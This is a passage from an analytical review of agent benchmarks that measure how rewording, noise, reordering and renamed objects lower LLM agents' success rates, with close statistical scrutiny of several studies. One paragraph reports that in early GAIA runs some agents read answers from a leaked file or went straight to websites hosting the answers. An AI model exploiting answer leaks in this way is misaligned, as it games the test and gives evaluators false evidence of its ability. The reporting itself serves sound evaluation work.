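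Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but have trouble with rephrased requests. Their fault test may partly explain this, because few of its faults reach the agent. The software makes 20% of tool calls fail, but in the published pseudocode it then retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) return an error to the agent. An agent that makes ten calls would see no errors in about 80% of its runs, whereas the paraphrase test rewords every task. A fault test that let more errors through might have shown a smaller difference.

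The losses also depend on the benchmark. Most of the leading models lost little on the airline tasks, but several dropped markedly on GAIA under the same kind of rewriting. Results from what appears to be an earlier round, with fewer agents, show the size of the gap. In Princeton University's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the median prompt robustness of 13 agents is 0.93, and only one agent scores below 0.84. In Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA*, the median of 12 agents is 0.86, and four score 0.73 or less.

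The team attributes this to the airline agent having few options. However a customer phrases a flight change, the request leads to a small set of valid tool calls, which limits the damage from a misreading. A GAIA agent that reads a question slightly differently may start an entirely different web search and build on what it finds. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it, and the benchmarks differ in other ways. An airline agent can ask the customer what she meant, which isn't possible in GAIA. GAIA also accepts only one form of answer, so if a rewrite makes the required form less clear, the agent could fail even after finding the right fact.

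Even a very reliable agent can solve far fewer GAIA questions when they are reworded. The top agent on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA solves 68.5% of the questions and scores 0.99 under tool faults and 0.98 under environment changes. Its overall robustness, the average of those two scores and its paraphrase score, is 0.91, which implies a paraphrase score of about 0.76. When the questions are worded casually, it therefore solves about 52% of them, losing roughly a quarter of its successes.

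### Named models and the trend over time

Princeton University publishes separate results on the airline tasks for some models. *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* come from the final round of 15 agents. *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* come from a round of 13 agents.

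| Model | Released | Success rate, original wording | Prompt robustness | Round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 1.00 | 15 agents |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 42.3% | 0.74 | 13 agents |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.87 | 15 agents |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | December 2025 | 67.7% | 0.89 | 13 agents |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 1.00 | 15 agents |

The label "xhigh" refers to a setting in which the model reasons for longer before it acts. The oldest model, Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest, GPT-5.5, have the best scores, but a 1.00 means less for Claude 3 Haiku, which solved one in five tasks and so had few successes to lose. GPT-5.5 solved about four in five and kept solving them when the requests were rewritten.

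These scores come from few attempts. In the final round, the success rates of 79.5%, 60.3% and 20.5% correspond to 62, 47 and 16 successes in 78 attempts. That would mean three attempts at each of the 26 tasks. The paper describes five, but none of the three percentages is possible with 130 attempts. GPT-5.2's ratio of 0.872 corresponds to 41 successes on the paraphrases against 47 on the originals, a fall from 60.3% to 52.6%. If the paraphrased runs were about as noisy as the original ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve. For Claude 3 Haiku, one more or one fewer success on the paraphrases changes the ratio by 0.06. One model's airline score is therefore weak evidence of whether it is sensitive to wording, and a pattern across many models deserves more trust.

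GAIA has more than six times as many tasks as the airline benchmark, so its results are more reliable. The tracker averages the two benchmarks, so a model's GAIA score can be calculated from its combined and airline scores. GPT-5.5 has a combined score of 0.95 and a GAIA score of about 0.90, while Claude 3 Haiku has a combined score of 0.83 and a GAIA score of about 0.66. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a GAIA success rate of 62.8%, which paraphrasing lowers by about 6 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku loses about 4 points from a success rate of only 13%, a much larger proportional loss than the newer model's.

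Rabanser and colleagues see modest improvement in prompt robustness among the latest models. Most of their reliability measures barely change with release date or success rate, but robustness on GAIA is one of the exceptions. The tracker's combined scores are consistent with this, averaging 0.89 under paraphrases for the five models with the highest success rates and 0.85 for the five with the lowest. The best score, 0.96, belongs to a model that solves only about half of its tasks.

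The earlier GAIA results separate stronger from weaker agents more sharply. All six agents that solved more than 37% of the questions scored at least 0.87 under paraphrases, and the six that solved less than 35% scored between 0.60 and 0.84. The airline results from that round show no such split. The weakest agent, which solved 32.1% of the tasks, scored a perfect 1.00, while an agent that solved 72.3% scored 0.85. If newer models do cope better with casual wording, the gain is easier to see on open-ended questions.

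The sharper division is less trustworthy because agents in the earlier GAIA runs could access the correct answers, a flaw the team discovered while preparing the final version. A file in the agent's working directory contained the answer, file paths included the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that host copies of the questions and answers. The team fixed these leaks before publishing its final results.

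The leaks could have distorted the paraphrase scores in either direction. An agent that searches a leaked copy for its question will find the original wording more easily, so its success rate would fall on the paraphrases even if it understood them. An agent that reads the answer from its own directory succeeds however the question is phrased, which would hide any sensitivity to wording. The GAIA scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku are the better guide to the trend because they come from the final data.

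It is also unclear how far the results extend to coding agents. GAIA includes tasks that require running code, but neither benchmark includes repairing a real program. The team ran each benchmark with only one scaffold and left widely used coding scaffolds, such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, to future work. Running tests might help a coding agent notice that it has misunderstood the request, but the agent might also spend a long time fixing the wrong thing.

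### ReliabilityBench's drop of nine points

In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta reports that the success rate of agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the requests were moderately altered. The test had 20 tasks, five each from scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. It used two types of agent, ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion, which also reviews its failures and revises its approach. With GPT-4o, the success rate on the same tasks fell a little less, from 95.0% to 88.8%.

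Gupta takes the drop as evidence of "real brittleness to paraphrasing", but the altered requests contain much more than paraphrase. The light level of alteration in the experiments uses synonyms, different date formats and reordered constraints. The medium level, where success is 88.1%, adds paraphrasing, irrelevant information and corrections in the middle of the task. If a customer asks for a meeting at three and then says "no, make it four", the request is still clear, but the agent has to notice the change and discard the first time, which is a different skill from recognising a synonym. The medium level in the experiments is also harder than suggested by Gupta's formal definitions, which place paraphrases and corrections at a heavier level.

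At each level of alteration, the experiment made 160 attempts, running every task twice for each combination of agent type and tool condition (with or without injected faults). The reported success rates of 96.9% and 88.1% match 155 and 141 successes out of 160. Out of the 80 fault-free attempts alone, they would require 77.5 and 70.5 successes, which is impossible, so the rates must combine runs with and without faults. Faults were equally common at both levels, so they can't explain the drop by themselves. They could enlarge it, for instance if an agent already confused by a correction also gives up more easily after a timeout. The combined rates don't show how much of the drop would remain if the tools always worked.

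The sample of twenty tasks is also very small. Each task accounts for eight of the 160 attempts at a given level, so two badly rewritten tasks that failed every time could account for the whole loss of 14 successes. A fall from 155 to 141 would be hard to attribute to chance if all the attempts were independent, but eight attempts at the same task are far from independent.

The evidence for a difference between the two types of agent is even weaker. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, ReAct's success rate fell from 97.5 to 90.0% and Reflexion's from 96.3 to 86.3%, a loss of six and eight successes out of 80 attempts each. Gupta concludes from this that simpler agents hold up better under stress. The paper also reports the same two drops, 7.5 and 10.0 points, as the effect of tool faults on these agents. This may be a coincidence, or one pair of figures may be mislabeled.

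The evidence supports only a rough estimate that a mixture of synonyms, reordering, distractions and corrections lowered two older models' success rates by 6 to 9 percentage points on short tasks that they could almost always do. That is a serious loss for an agent that starts near 97%, because its failure rate almost quadruples, from 3.1% to 11.9%.

### When the altered request asks for something less clear

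A much broader test of imperfect users gives an average drop of similar size, but from requests that often changed in meaning. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, studied logs of real conversations between people and agents and sorted the users' lapses into five kinds:

- instructions that leave out constraints
- instructions that contradict each other over the course of a conversation
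- large amounts of irrelevant information
- drifting from one topic to another
- questions that probe the limits of what the agent knows

Of these changes, only adding irrelevant information clearly preserves a request's meaning. If a customer first asks for an aisle seat and later for a window seat, the agent must decide which request to follow or ask her. The study requires every altered task to remain solvable, but a solvable task can still lack a detail that the agent has to ask for. The results therefore reflect both an agent's sensitivity to phrasing and its ability to handle an unclear or inconsistent customer.

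Wang and colleagues also meant the alterations to be difficult. They had a language model write them and repeatedly adjusted that model's instructions to make a strong reference agent fail as often as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. They then froze the instructions and used them for every agent. The results are therefore closer to how agents would perform with a difficult customer than with a typical one. The Princeton team, by contrast, asked GPT-4o to imitate ordinary typing and didn't select for versions that caused failures.

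The study applied this "user noise" to τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and to VitaBench, another benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated user over several turns. It lists results for 25 model configurations, with some models appearing both with and without extended reasoning:

| | τ²-bench | VitaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 7.2 points | 7.9 points |
| Smallest drop | 2 points | 0 points |
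| Largest drop | 12 points | 13 points |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 81 to 72% | 53 to 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 73 to 65% | 51 to 41% |
| o3 | 70 to 68% | 50 to 44% |

The repeated runs had standard deviations of up to 4 points, so the smallest drops may be due to chance. The overall pattern is much harder to attribute to chance, because all 25 configurations scored lower on τ²-bench and all but one did on VitaBench. Extended reasoning gave little protection on τ²-bench, where configurations that used it lost 6.8 points on average and those that didn't lost 7.4. The small drop for o3 on τ²-bench is odd, since Wang and colleagues name o3 as an example of the reference agent that the alterations were designed to defeat.

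These averages agree with Gupta's 6 to 9 points but do little to confirm them, because the two studies altered different things, on tasks of very different difficulty. An adversarial mix that includes contradictions could easily have produced larger drops. The drops also don't give a safe upper limit for the effect of wording alone, because an agent may handle an unclear customer well by asking questions and still misread a clear request in unfamiliar phrasing.

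In *AgentPerturb*, Xu and colleagues found that success rates on Toolathlon fell most when they removed needed information from the requests, so that drop is no better an estimate of the effect of wording.

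## Rewording compared with reordering, reformatting and added detail

To find out which part of a realistic rewrite lowers an agent's success rate, a researcher has to change one thing at a time, such as the wording of a question or the order of its sentences. In *AgentDiff*, a large experiment of this kind, Zhang and Guo applied five separate changes to questions from three benchmarks. They report that paraphrases and synonyms change the final answer 19.7 percentage points more often than reordering, reformatting or adding detail does. Some other evidence also suggests that rewording has the larger effect, but the size of the gap is doubtful because their follow-up on a new model found a gap of only about one point.

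### One question under five changes

The paper prints no altered questions, so here is an invented one in the style of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems and one of the three benchmarks:

- Original: "Museum tickets cost $12 each. A guidebook costs $5. Maria buys three tickets and one guidebook. How much does she spend?"
- Paraphrase: "The museum charges $12 per ticket and $5 for a guidebook. If Maria gets three tickets and one guidebook, what is her total?"
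- Synonyms: "Museum tickets cost $12 each. A guidebook costs $5. Maria purchases three tickets and one guidebook. How much does she pay?"
- Reordering: "Maria buys three tickets and one guidebook. A guidebook costs $5. Museum tickets cost $12 each. How much does she spend?"
- Format: the original as a bulleted list of three facts, with the question on its own line
- Irrelevant sentence: the original, plus "The museum has a blue front door."

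The answer is $41 every time. Zhang and Guo call the paraphrase and the synonyms "meaning-bearing rewrites" and the other three "presentation changes". The names are a little confusing, since all five are supposed to keep the meaning, but only the first two replace the words that carry the content.

Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote the paraphrases and synonyms under instructions to keep names, numbers and units. The larger Qwen2.5-7B then checked them for equivalence and rejected any whose correct answer seemed to differ from the original's. Ordinary code made the three presentation changes, and a simpler check confirmed that the numbers, units and question words were still there.

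The other two benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition problems, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The ten models ranged from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and seven had 9 billion parameters or fewer. Each model used two scaffolds, ReAct and chain-of-thought. In chain-of-thought, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers and uses no tools, so about half of the experiment does not test agents in the sense used here.

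The study tested 60 combinations of ten models, three benchmarks and two scaffolds, plus eight more that compared different writers of paraphrases, for a total of 68. Each combination used 20 to 50 questions, which gave 1,530 runs on original questions and about 11,150 on altered ones. One altered version per change would give at most 7,650 altered runs, so some questions must have had several versions of the same change, though the paper doesn't explain how many.

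### Matching the size of the edits

For each combination, Zhang and Guo calculated the inconsistency rate under each change and then compared the two groups:

Δ = (*IR*_paraphrase + *IR*_synonyms) / 2 − (*IR*_order + *IR*_format + *IR*_extra) / 3

If rewording changed 30% of answers on average and presentation changes altered 10%, Δ would be 20 points.

A paraphrase usually changes more of the text than a new line break does, so a positive Δ might only mean that bigger edits do more damage. To rule this out, Zhang and Guo measured each edit by the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, scaled by length. Paraphrases averaged 0.48, extra sentences 0.49, reordering 0.28, synonyms 0.26 and format changes 0.08. They then sorted the altered questions of each combination into ten bins by edit size and kept equal numbers of rewordings and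 presentation changes in every bin. A bin with twelve rewordings and five presentation changes would contribute five of each.

Matching barely changed the average gap, which was 18.9 points before and 19.7 after, and the gap was positive in 64 of the 68 combinations. But the median fell from 18.8 to 15.5 points, so a minority of very large gaps pulls up the average. Three other measures of edit size, based on shared words, a numerical representation of meaning, and length, gave gaps between 18.9 and 20.9 points.

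In the shared-words version, hardly any paraphrase can match a reordered question, because reordering keeps every word and so registers little or no change on that measure. The remaining questions on the presentation side should be mostly those with an irrelevant sentence added. The gap stayed about the same size, which suggests that rewording changed more answers than an irrelevant sentence did, and not only more than a trivial change of layout.

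Zhang and Guo report only group averages, not the inconsistency rate for each single change. Δ could be the same whether all three presentation changes had a small effect, or an irrelevant sentence was nearly as disruptive as a synonym and layout had no effect.

The lack of reruns matters less for Δ than for the separate rates. Run-to-run variation raises both groups' inconsistency rates by about the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes most of it. But without reruns, nobody can tell whether order, layout and extra sentences had any effect.

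### A gap of twenty points or of one

The gap varies enormously from one part of the study to another:

| Combinations | Number | Average gap (points) | With a positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, matched by edit size | 68 | +19.7 | 64 |
| Without Qwen models | 48 | +11.1 | – |
| Earlier set, capable models on easier tasks | 12 | +13.0 | 10 |
| Earlier set, weak models or competition maths | 16 | −1.6 | 4 |
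| New model, easier tasks | 4 | +1.1 | 3 |
| New model, competition maths | 2 | +0.4 | 1 |

Leaving out the Qwen models nearly halves the average, to 11.1 points, which implies that the 20 Qwen combinations averaged about 40. Two of the ten models are Qwen models, but they supply 20 of the 68 combinations. Testing every model on three benchmarks with two scaffolds would give 60 combinations. The eight non-Qwen models account for exactly 48 of those, so the eight extra combinations must all use Qwen models. For a reader interested in language models in general, 11.1 is the better summary of this panel.

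The last four rows show how Zhang and Guo tested a prediction on a model they had not used before, Qwen2.5-14B. They had concluded from earlier results that the gap appears when a capable model works on tasks it can handle, but not for weak models or competition maths. They fixed this division before the test. Qwen2.5-14B answered 81% of questions correctly on average, so they classed it as capable and expected a clear gap on GSM8K and HotpotQA.

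The paper presents the result as a confirmation, with a gap of 10.0 points where a gap was predicted and −1.4 where none was. Those figures pool the new model's six combinations with 28 old ones. The new model alone shows 1.1 points against 0.4, which is no real difference. The test used only 200 runs per combination, enough for about 33 questions if each needs one original run and five altered ones. It could easily have missed a gap of a few points, though a gap near 20 should have been obvious.

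The earlier results are also hard to reconcile with the headline result. Only 14 of those 28 combinations have a positive gap, but at least 64 of the full set of 68 do. If the 28 are part of the 68, the two counts can't both come from the same measurements. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

An appendix gives another reason for doubt. Xiaomi's model MiMo-v2.5-Pro rechecked 1,486 of the decisions that Qwen2.5-7B had made as a judge, and the two agreed only moderately (Cohen's κ was 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). With MiMo-v2.5-Pro's decisions, the gap was positive in 20 of 36 combinations, compared with the 18 expected by chance.

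### Whether the rewrites kept the meaning

A 3-billion-parameter model can easily change a question's meaning while rephrasing it. If it reworded the museum problem as "Maria buys three tickets, each with a guidebook," the correct answer would become $51. An agent that read the new question correctly would change its answer, and the study would count this as sensitivity to wording. The equivalence check should catch such cases, but it is run by a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, which may well miss some.

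Mistakes of this kind raise the inconsistency rate of the rewordings only, because code that adds bullet points can't change one guidebook to three. Reordering can instead make a problem unclear. If a problem says "On Saturday the shop sold 40 books. On Sunday it sold half as many," swapping the two sentences leaves "half as many" with nothing to refer to. The check on presentation changes would pass the faulty version because all the numbers are still there. Faulty reorderings like this would make the gap look smaller than it is.

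Altered meaning could therefore explain part of the gap, but the new model's result suggests that it doesn't explain most of it. If 15% of the rewrites had changed the correct answer, a model as capable as Qwen2.5-14B should have changed its answer on most of them, and its gap would have been well above one point. This reasoning assumes that the follow-up test used the same rewriter, and that the presentation changes didn't cause a similar number of changed answers for other reasons.

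Zhang and Guo tried using other models to write the rewrites for eight combinations. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the combinations with large gaps were mostly the same as before (a correlation of 0.79). With MiMo-v2.5-Pro, the correlation dropped to 0.34, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight data points. So which agents look sensitive to rewording seems to depend partly on which model does the rewording.

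The inconsistency rate counts changed answers whether they get better or worse, so even a real gap of 11 or 20 points would not mean an equal loss of success. A 1-billion-parameter model probably gets most competition problems wrong however they are worded, so many of its changed answers will replace one wrong number with another. Zhang and Guo recorded accuracy for each combination but do not report how much accuracy the agents lost under each kind of change.

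### Where the reasoning starts to drift

Zhang and Guo also compared the 1,800 runs of Qwen2.5-14B step by step. They matched each altered run with the original run of the same question and measured how similar the agent's written thoughts were at each step. At the first step, the similarity was about the same for rewording and presentation changes. From the second step on, the thoughts in reworded runs were 5.6 to 10.5 points less similar to the original (on a 100-point scale) than those in runs with presentation changes.

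Zhang and Guo also counted the steps after the first difference that matched no later step in the original run. Rewording added an average of 0.17 of these steps per run, or about one in every six runs. They call the pattern "stealth divergence" because someone who watched only the agent's first action would see nothing unusual. In the museum problem, both runs might begin by listing the prices, and then one might total the tickets first while the other adds up the whole basket.

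The authors suggest that this drift explains the changed answers. But Qwen2.5-14B is the model whose answers hardly differed between the two kinds of change, so the drift was mostly harmless in these runs. It may also arise simply because models tend to reuse the words of the question. An agent asked what Maria "purchases" will probably write about purchases, and a comparison of texts can count this as drift even when the arithmetic is identical.

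The pattern also did not hold throughout the main panel. Among runs where the answer changed, rewording led to longer detours on GSM8K (0.38 of a step) and made no difference on MATH. On HotpotQA it was associated with slightly shorter detours, though this could be chance. HotpotQA is the closest of the three to what agents do because it involves several documents.

### Reordering can matter more for some models

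A smaller experiment on reasoning problems produced different results for reordering. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 19 problems from subjects such as physics, economics and statistics. Each problem appeared in eight versions, including the original as a control, a paraphrase, one with the facts in a new order and one with extra explanation.

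Each solution's score measures its similarity to a reference solution, where 1 means the two texts are nearly equivalent in meaning. Reordering the facts lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 0.171 and that of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by 0.270. These drops are large because the models' average scores were only 0.470 and 0.445. Extra explanation lowered the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and the gpt-oss models but slightly raised those of the Qwen3 models. Presenting the problem as an exam question or a business case made little difference to most models' scores.

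These scores measure how closely a solution resembles the reference, not whether it succeeds, so a solution that slips in its last line and answers $42 instead of $41 would still score well. Each model attempted each version only once, with random sampling on and a limit of 1,024 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b usually reason at length, so some of their low scores may come from solutions that were cut off. With only 19 problems, a few such cases would move the average. Still, the study shows that Zhang and Guo's finding that rewording hurts more than reordering may not hold with other models and a different scoring method.

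### Order, layout and extra detail in tasks with tools

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested the effect of sentence order or list layout alone in multi-step agent tasks with working tools. Gupta used such tasks but combined reordering with other changes. The published evidence on single changes comes mostly from tests of one tool call, where small changes have small effects.

The function-calling test by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, comes closest to isolating the effects of layout and harmless detail. Neither changed average accuracy by more than about 2 points. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested rewording in a similar setting, using 21 models and 199 requests that each needed a tool call. Typos and paraphrases in the request or the tool descriptions reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Misleading information about the tools reduced it by about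 40%, and an error on the first call reduced it by about 30%.

Those two results make a 20-point difference between rewording and layout unlikely, at least for short requests. One likely reason is that the model has few valid tool calls to choose from, which is the explanation the Princeton team gave for its airline tasks. In a maths problem, the model has to decide what to calculate and in which order.

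The Princeton results also offer some indirect support for the direction of Zhang and Guo's finding. The typical model's performance dropped more under casual rewording than under environment changes, which on GAIA included some reformatting. But both tests mixed in other changes, so they don't cleanly compare layout with wording.

Added detail seems to do more harm when there is a lot of it or when it resembles the task. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models on requests altered in four ways: indirect phrasing, vagueness, distraction and contradiction. Success averaged 97.9% on the clean requests and 77.3% on the altered ones, and distraction was the most damaging. Success fell much further when the changes were more severe. Across all four kinds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 100% to 97.4% at the lightest level and to 51.0% at the heaviest, while Gemini 2.5 Flash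 fell from 95.8% to 90.1% and then to 37.5%.

The distractions in this test can include a second goal or something that sounds close to the real request, so they aren't always harmless detail in the sense used here. About 90% of the failures on altered requests came from choosing the wrong tool. In one task, the user wants a metro route from a hotel to an exhibition centre, and the available tools include one that calculates routes and another that only estimates travel time. A passing remark about being in a hurry could lead an agent to choose the wrong one, while a remark about the hotel's breakfast probably wouldn't.

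Xu and colleagues tested how irrelevant text affects recent models on long tasks. Their instructions for padding the user's request called for at least 300 words of backstory, two or three repetitions of the main requirement, or a digression about unrelated work. They also padded the agent's procedures, its earlier conversation and its list of tools. On APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, this padding did more damage than removing needed information or inserting errors.

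The five models in that comparison lost about 17 points on average across all the alterations. Padding was the worst kind, so it must have lowered scores by at least that much. The scores give partial credit, so they are not success rates. The drop also varied widely between models. Across all the alterations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88 points to 47, while Kimi-K3 went from 40 to 39. The figures for single models are rough because there were only 25 tasks and one run of each version.

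Xu and colleagues also asked the model that wrote the padding to make changes that would mislead a careless agent, while keeping every true fact. Mentioning a blue front door in a four-sentence problem is a much milder test than adding 300 words about someone else's project, and an agent's success on the first is a poor predictor of its success on the second.

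## Synonyms and indirect requests in household and robot tasks

In household and robot tasks, giving an object a different name usually lowers success rates more than any other kind of rewording. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* shows this with ALFWorld-Para, a set of 6,554 reworded requests for a simulated household. One agent, GiGPO-7B, completes 95.8% of tasks with the original wording and 61.8% on average across the rewordings. When the request uses synonyms for the objects, the agent completes only 12.1%.

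GiGPO-7B was trained in that household on requests built from 12 sentence templates, which always used the same name for each object. Its results show how heavily an agent can rely on its training phrases, but they are less useful for predicting how rewording affects a large general-purpose agent.

### One household request in twelve wordings

ALFWorld is a household simulator that works entirely in text. At each step the agent reads what it can see and which actions are possible, then picks one. In one example it starts in a room with a bed, a dining table, four drawers, a bin and two side tables. It goes to the dining table, finds "book 3" and takes it, and then only has to carry it to a side table. The agent has 50 steps and must open a drawer to find out what is inside.

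ALFWorld-Para takes 226 requests from this simulator and changes the way they express the action, the names of the objects, or both. For the request "put a book in sidetable", the single changes look like this:

| Part changed | Kind of change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Extra adverb | directly put a book in the sidetable |
| Action | Synonym | set a book in the sidetable |
| Action | Two linked verbs | grasp a book and put it in the sidetable |
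| Action | Subordinate clause | having found a book, put it in the sidetable |
| Action | Statement of need | I want a book inside the sidetable |
| Action | Polite request | could you put a book in the sidetable? |
| Action | Asking permission | may I get a book moved into the sidetable? |
| Action | Question | is the book in the sidetable yet? |
| Action | Hint | the sidetable is currently missing a book |
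| Objects | Extra adjective | put a hardcover book in the accent side table |
| Objects | Synonym | put a novel in the end table |

Combining each of the nine action changes with each of the two object changes gives another 18 types, for 29 in total. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one version of each type for each request, and a language model filtered out versions that seemed to change the task.

Some of these rewordings are loose paraphrases. A person who asks "is the book in the sidetable yet?" may only want a yes or no, and a person who asks for a novel doesn't want a cookbook. Neither problem arises in ALFWorld, because the agent can only act and the environment doesn't distinguish between kinds of books. Three members of the research team compared 328 of the rewordings with their originals. After the team settled disagreements, it judged that 319 of the rewordings (97.3%) still described the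 same task.

All nine doubtful cases came from word substitutions, such as "love apple" for a tomato and "cackleberry" for an egg, and the team left them in the benchmark. About a third of the sample had renamed objects. If all nine cases belong to that third, its error rate is about 8%, far too low to explain a fall from 95.8% to 12.1%.

### Success before and after rewording

The study tested five general-purpose models that used the ReAct scaffold and had no special training for household tasks. It also tested small Qwen2.5 models after reinforcement learning in the simulator, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. PPO, GRPO, GiGPO and StraTA are four such methods. A StraTA agent also writes itself a strategy at the start of each task.

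| Agent | Original wording | Reworded | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3-24B, prompted | 80.7% | 63.8% | 16.9 | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 82.1% | 60.1% | 22.0 | 26.8% |
| Phi-4-14B, prompted | 63.9% | 49.0% | 14.9 | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 31.4% | 17.8% | 13.6 | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 54.0% | 29.0% | 25.0 | 46.3% |
| PPO-7B | 86.0% | 49.8% | 36.2 | 42.1% |
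| GRPO-7B | 75.8% | 50.9% | 24.9 | 32.8% |
| GiGPO-7B | 95.8% | 61.8% | 34.0 | 35.5% |
| StraTA-7B | 92.1% | 62.5% | 29.6 | 32.1% |
| PPO-1.5B | 56.5% | 27.1% | 29.4 | 52.0% |
| GRPO-1.5B | 73.4% | 46.7% | 26.7 | 36.4% |
| GiGPO-1.5B | 84.4% | 53.8% | 30.6 | 36.3% |
| StraTA-1.5B | 91.6% | 53.2% | 38.4 | 41.9% |

Rewording removes most of the small models' advantage from training. GiGPO-7B beats the untrained Qwen3-14B by 13.7 points in the original wording and by 1.7 points in the other wordings. However, prompting also affects this comparison. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B solves 54.0% of tasks as a ReAct agent but only 24.2% in the run used as the baseline for the trained agents. Comparing each agent with its own original score gives safer evidence.

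Rewording also eliminates some training methods' leads over others, which matters to anyone who picks an agent from a leaderboard. PPO-7B leads GRPO-7B by 10.2 points with the original wording but trails it by 1.1 points after rewording. StraTA-1.5B goes from leading GiGPO-1.5B by 7.2 points to trailing it by 0.6. The ALFWorld-Para paper describes these changes as reversals, but deficits this small on the same 226 tasks are weak evidence that the order changed.

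### Renamed objects cause most of the loss

The averages hide a sharp split between kinds of request. This table groups the rewordings by what happened to the object names:

| Agent | Names unchanged | Extra adjective | Synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3-24B, prompted | 76.5% | 72.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 77.5% | 72.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 46.4% | 36.3% | 5.9% |
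| GiGPO-7B | 89.2% | 86.8% | 12.1% |
| StraTA-7B | 89.6% | 85.5% | 15.0% |
| StraTA-1.5B | 84.4% | 71.3% | 7.0% |

GiGPO-7B succeeds on nearly nine in ten of the requests that keep the objects' names but only about one in eight of those that replace them with synonyms, so its overall rate of 61.8% isn't typical of either group. Ten of the 29 types of rewording use object synonyms. If GiGPO-7B had done as well on those as it did on requests with extra adjectives, its overall rate would have been about 87.5%. Synonyms therefore account for roughly three quarters of its 34-point loss, and the loss would have been much smaller on a benchmark with fewer of them.

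Phrasing the action as a question or a hint also lowers success somewhat. The other seven ways of changing the action all keep a verb or an explicit request, and they barely change the typical agent's success. With object names unchanged, GiGPO-7B's success ranged from 56.2% to 95.1% across the nine action changes, and was lowest for questions and hints. (These figures come from runs with the team's remedy applied, but it hardly affects requests that keep the objects' names.) Extra adjectives usually lower the larger agents' success by a few points. Some small agents lose more, such as StraTA-1.5B, which dropped 13 points.

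Zhang and Guo grouped synonyms and paraphrases together as changes to the words that carry meaning. In ALFWorld, the effect depends heavily on which word changes. Replacing "put" with "set" barely affects the success rate, while replacing "book" with "novel" drastically lowers it.

The team repeated the experiment in ScienceWorld, a text simulator of science tasks, with four trained 7B agents and 82 instructions. The agents averaged 50.9 out of 100 with the original wording, between 50.4 and 52.2 when only the action was reworded, and 29.9 with synonyms for the objects. Even questions and hints did little harm. According to the team, this is because these instructions list several steps and the experiment reworded the action in only one of them.

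### Knowing a word and acting on it

One possible explanation is that training on a few templates made the small models forget what "novel" means. To test this, the team asked each model to match each of the benchmark's 111 substitute names to one of ALFWorld's 82 object labels, phrasing the question in five ways. Guessing would be right 1.2% of the time. The 7B models got almost 80% right and the 1.5B models about 50%, and reinforcement learning barely changed either figure. The names that the 7B models missed under all five phrasings were mostly odd, such as "bath tissue spindle" for a toilet paper holder.

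Trained agents often failed to pick up an object described by a synonym even when it was in view, so they were not failing only because they couldn't find it. Across all steps at which the target was in view and not yet picked up, they took it more than 90% of the time when the request used the original name, but only 20 to 56% of the time when it used a synonym.

The pick-up rate is measured per step, so an agent that has the book in view four times and takes it on the fourth scores 25%. The rate also leaves out the destination, which the synonym requests rename too. If an agent recognised the book half the time and the table half the time, independently, it would recognise both a quarter of the time. That may be why success with synonyms is lower than the pick-up rate.

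So the agents often leave the object where it is, even though they can match the word to its label and the object is in view. Unlike the task, the vocabulary test shows the model every label at once, which makes it easier. "Book" is then the only sensible match for "novel". In the simulator, an agent that sees "book 3" on the dining table hasn't seen every label. A drawer might contain something labelled "novel", so it can be reasonable to keep looking.

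Uncertainty about unseen objects, the team's explanation, is probably only part of the cause. In every training task, the request used the same word as the label in the room, so searching for an exact match always worked and nothing taught the agent to accept a near match. Robot arms also fail on synonyms when the objects are in plain view of their cameras, and closed drawers can't explain those failures. But the prompted models were never trained on the templates, and their success rates also drop a lot, so training may not fully explain the problem either.

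Asking the agent which object a phrase refers to helps less than expected from the vocabulary test. In one comparison, after every step GiGPO-7B had to name the visible object each phrase referred to, or answer "none", and software rewrote the request accordingly. Its success rate with synonyms rose only from 12.1% to 23.9%, while StraTA-7B's rose from 15.0% to 41.9%.

### BINDIntent rewrites the request

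The team's remedy, BINDIntent, leaves the agent alone and edits the request it reads. For "put a novel in the end table", it works like this:

1. A grammar parser picks out the names "novel" and "end table". BINDIntent handles each one separately.
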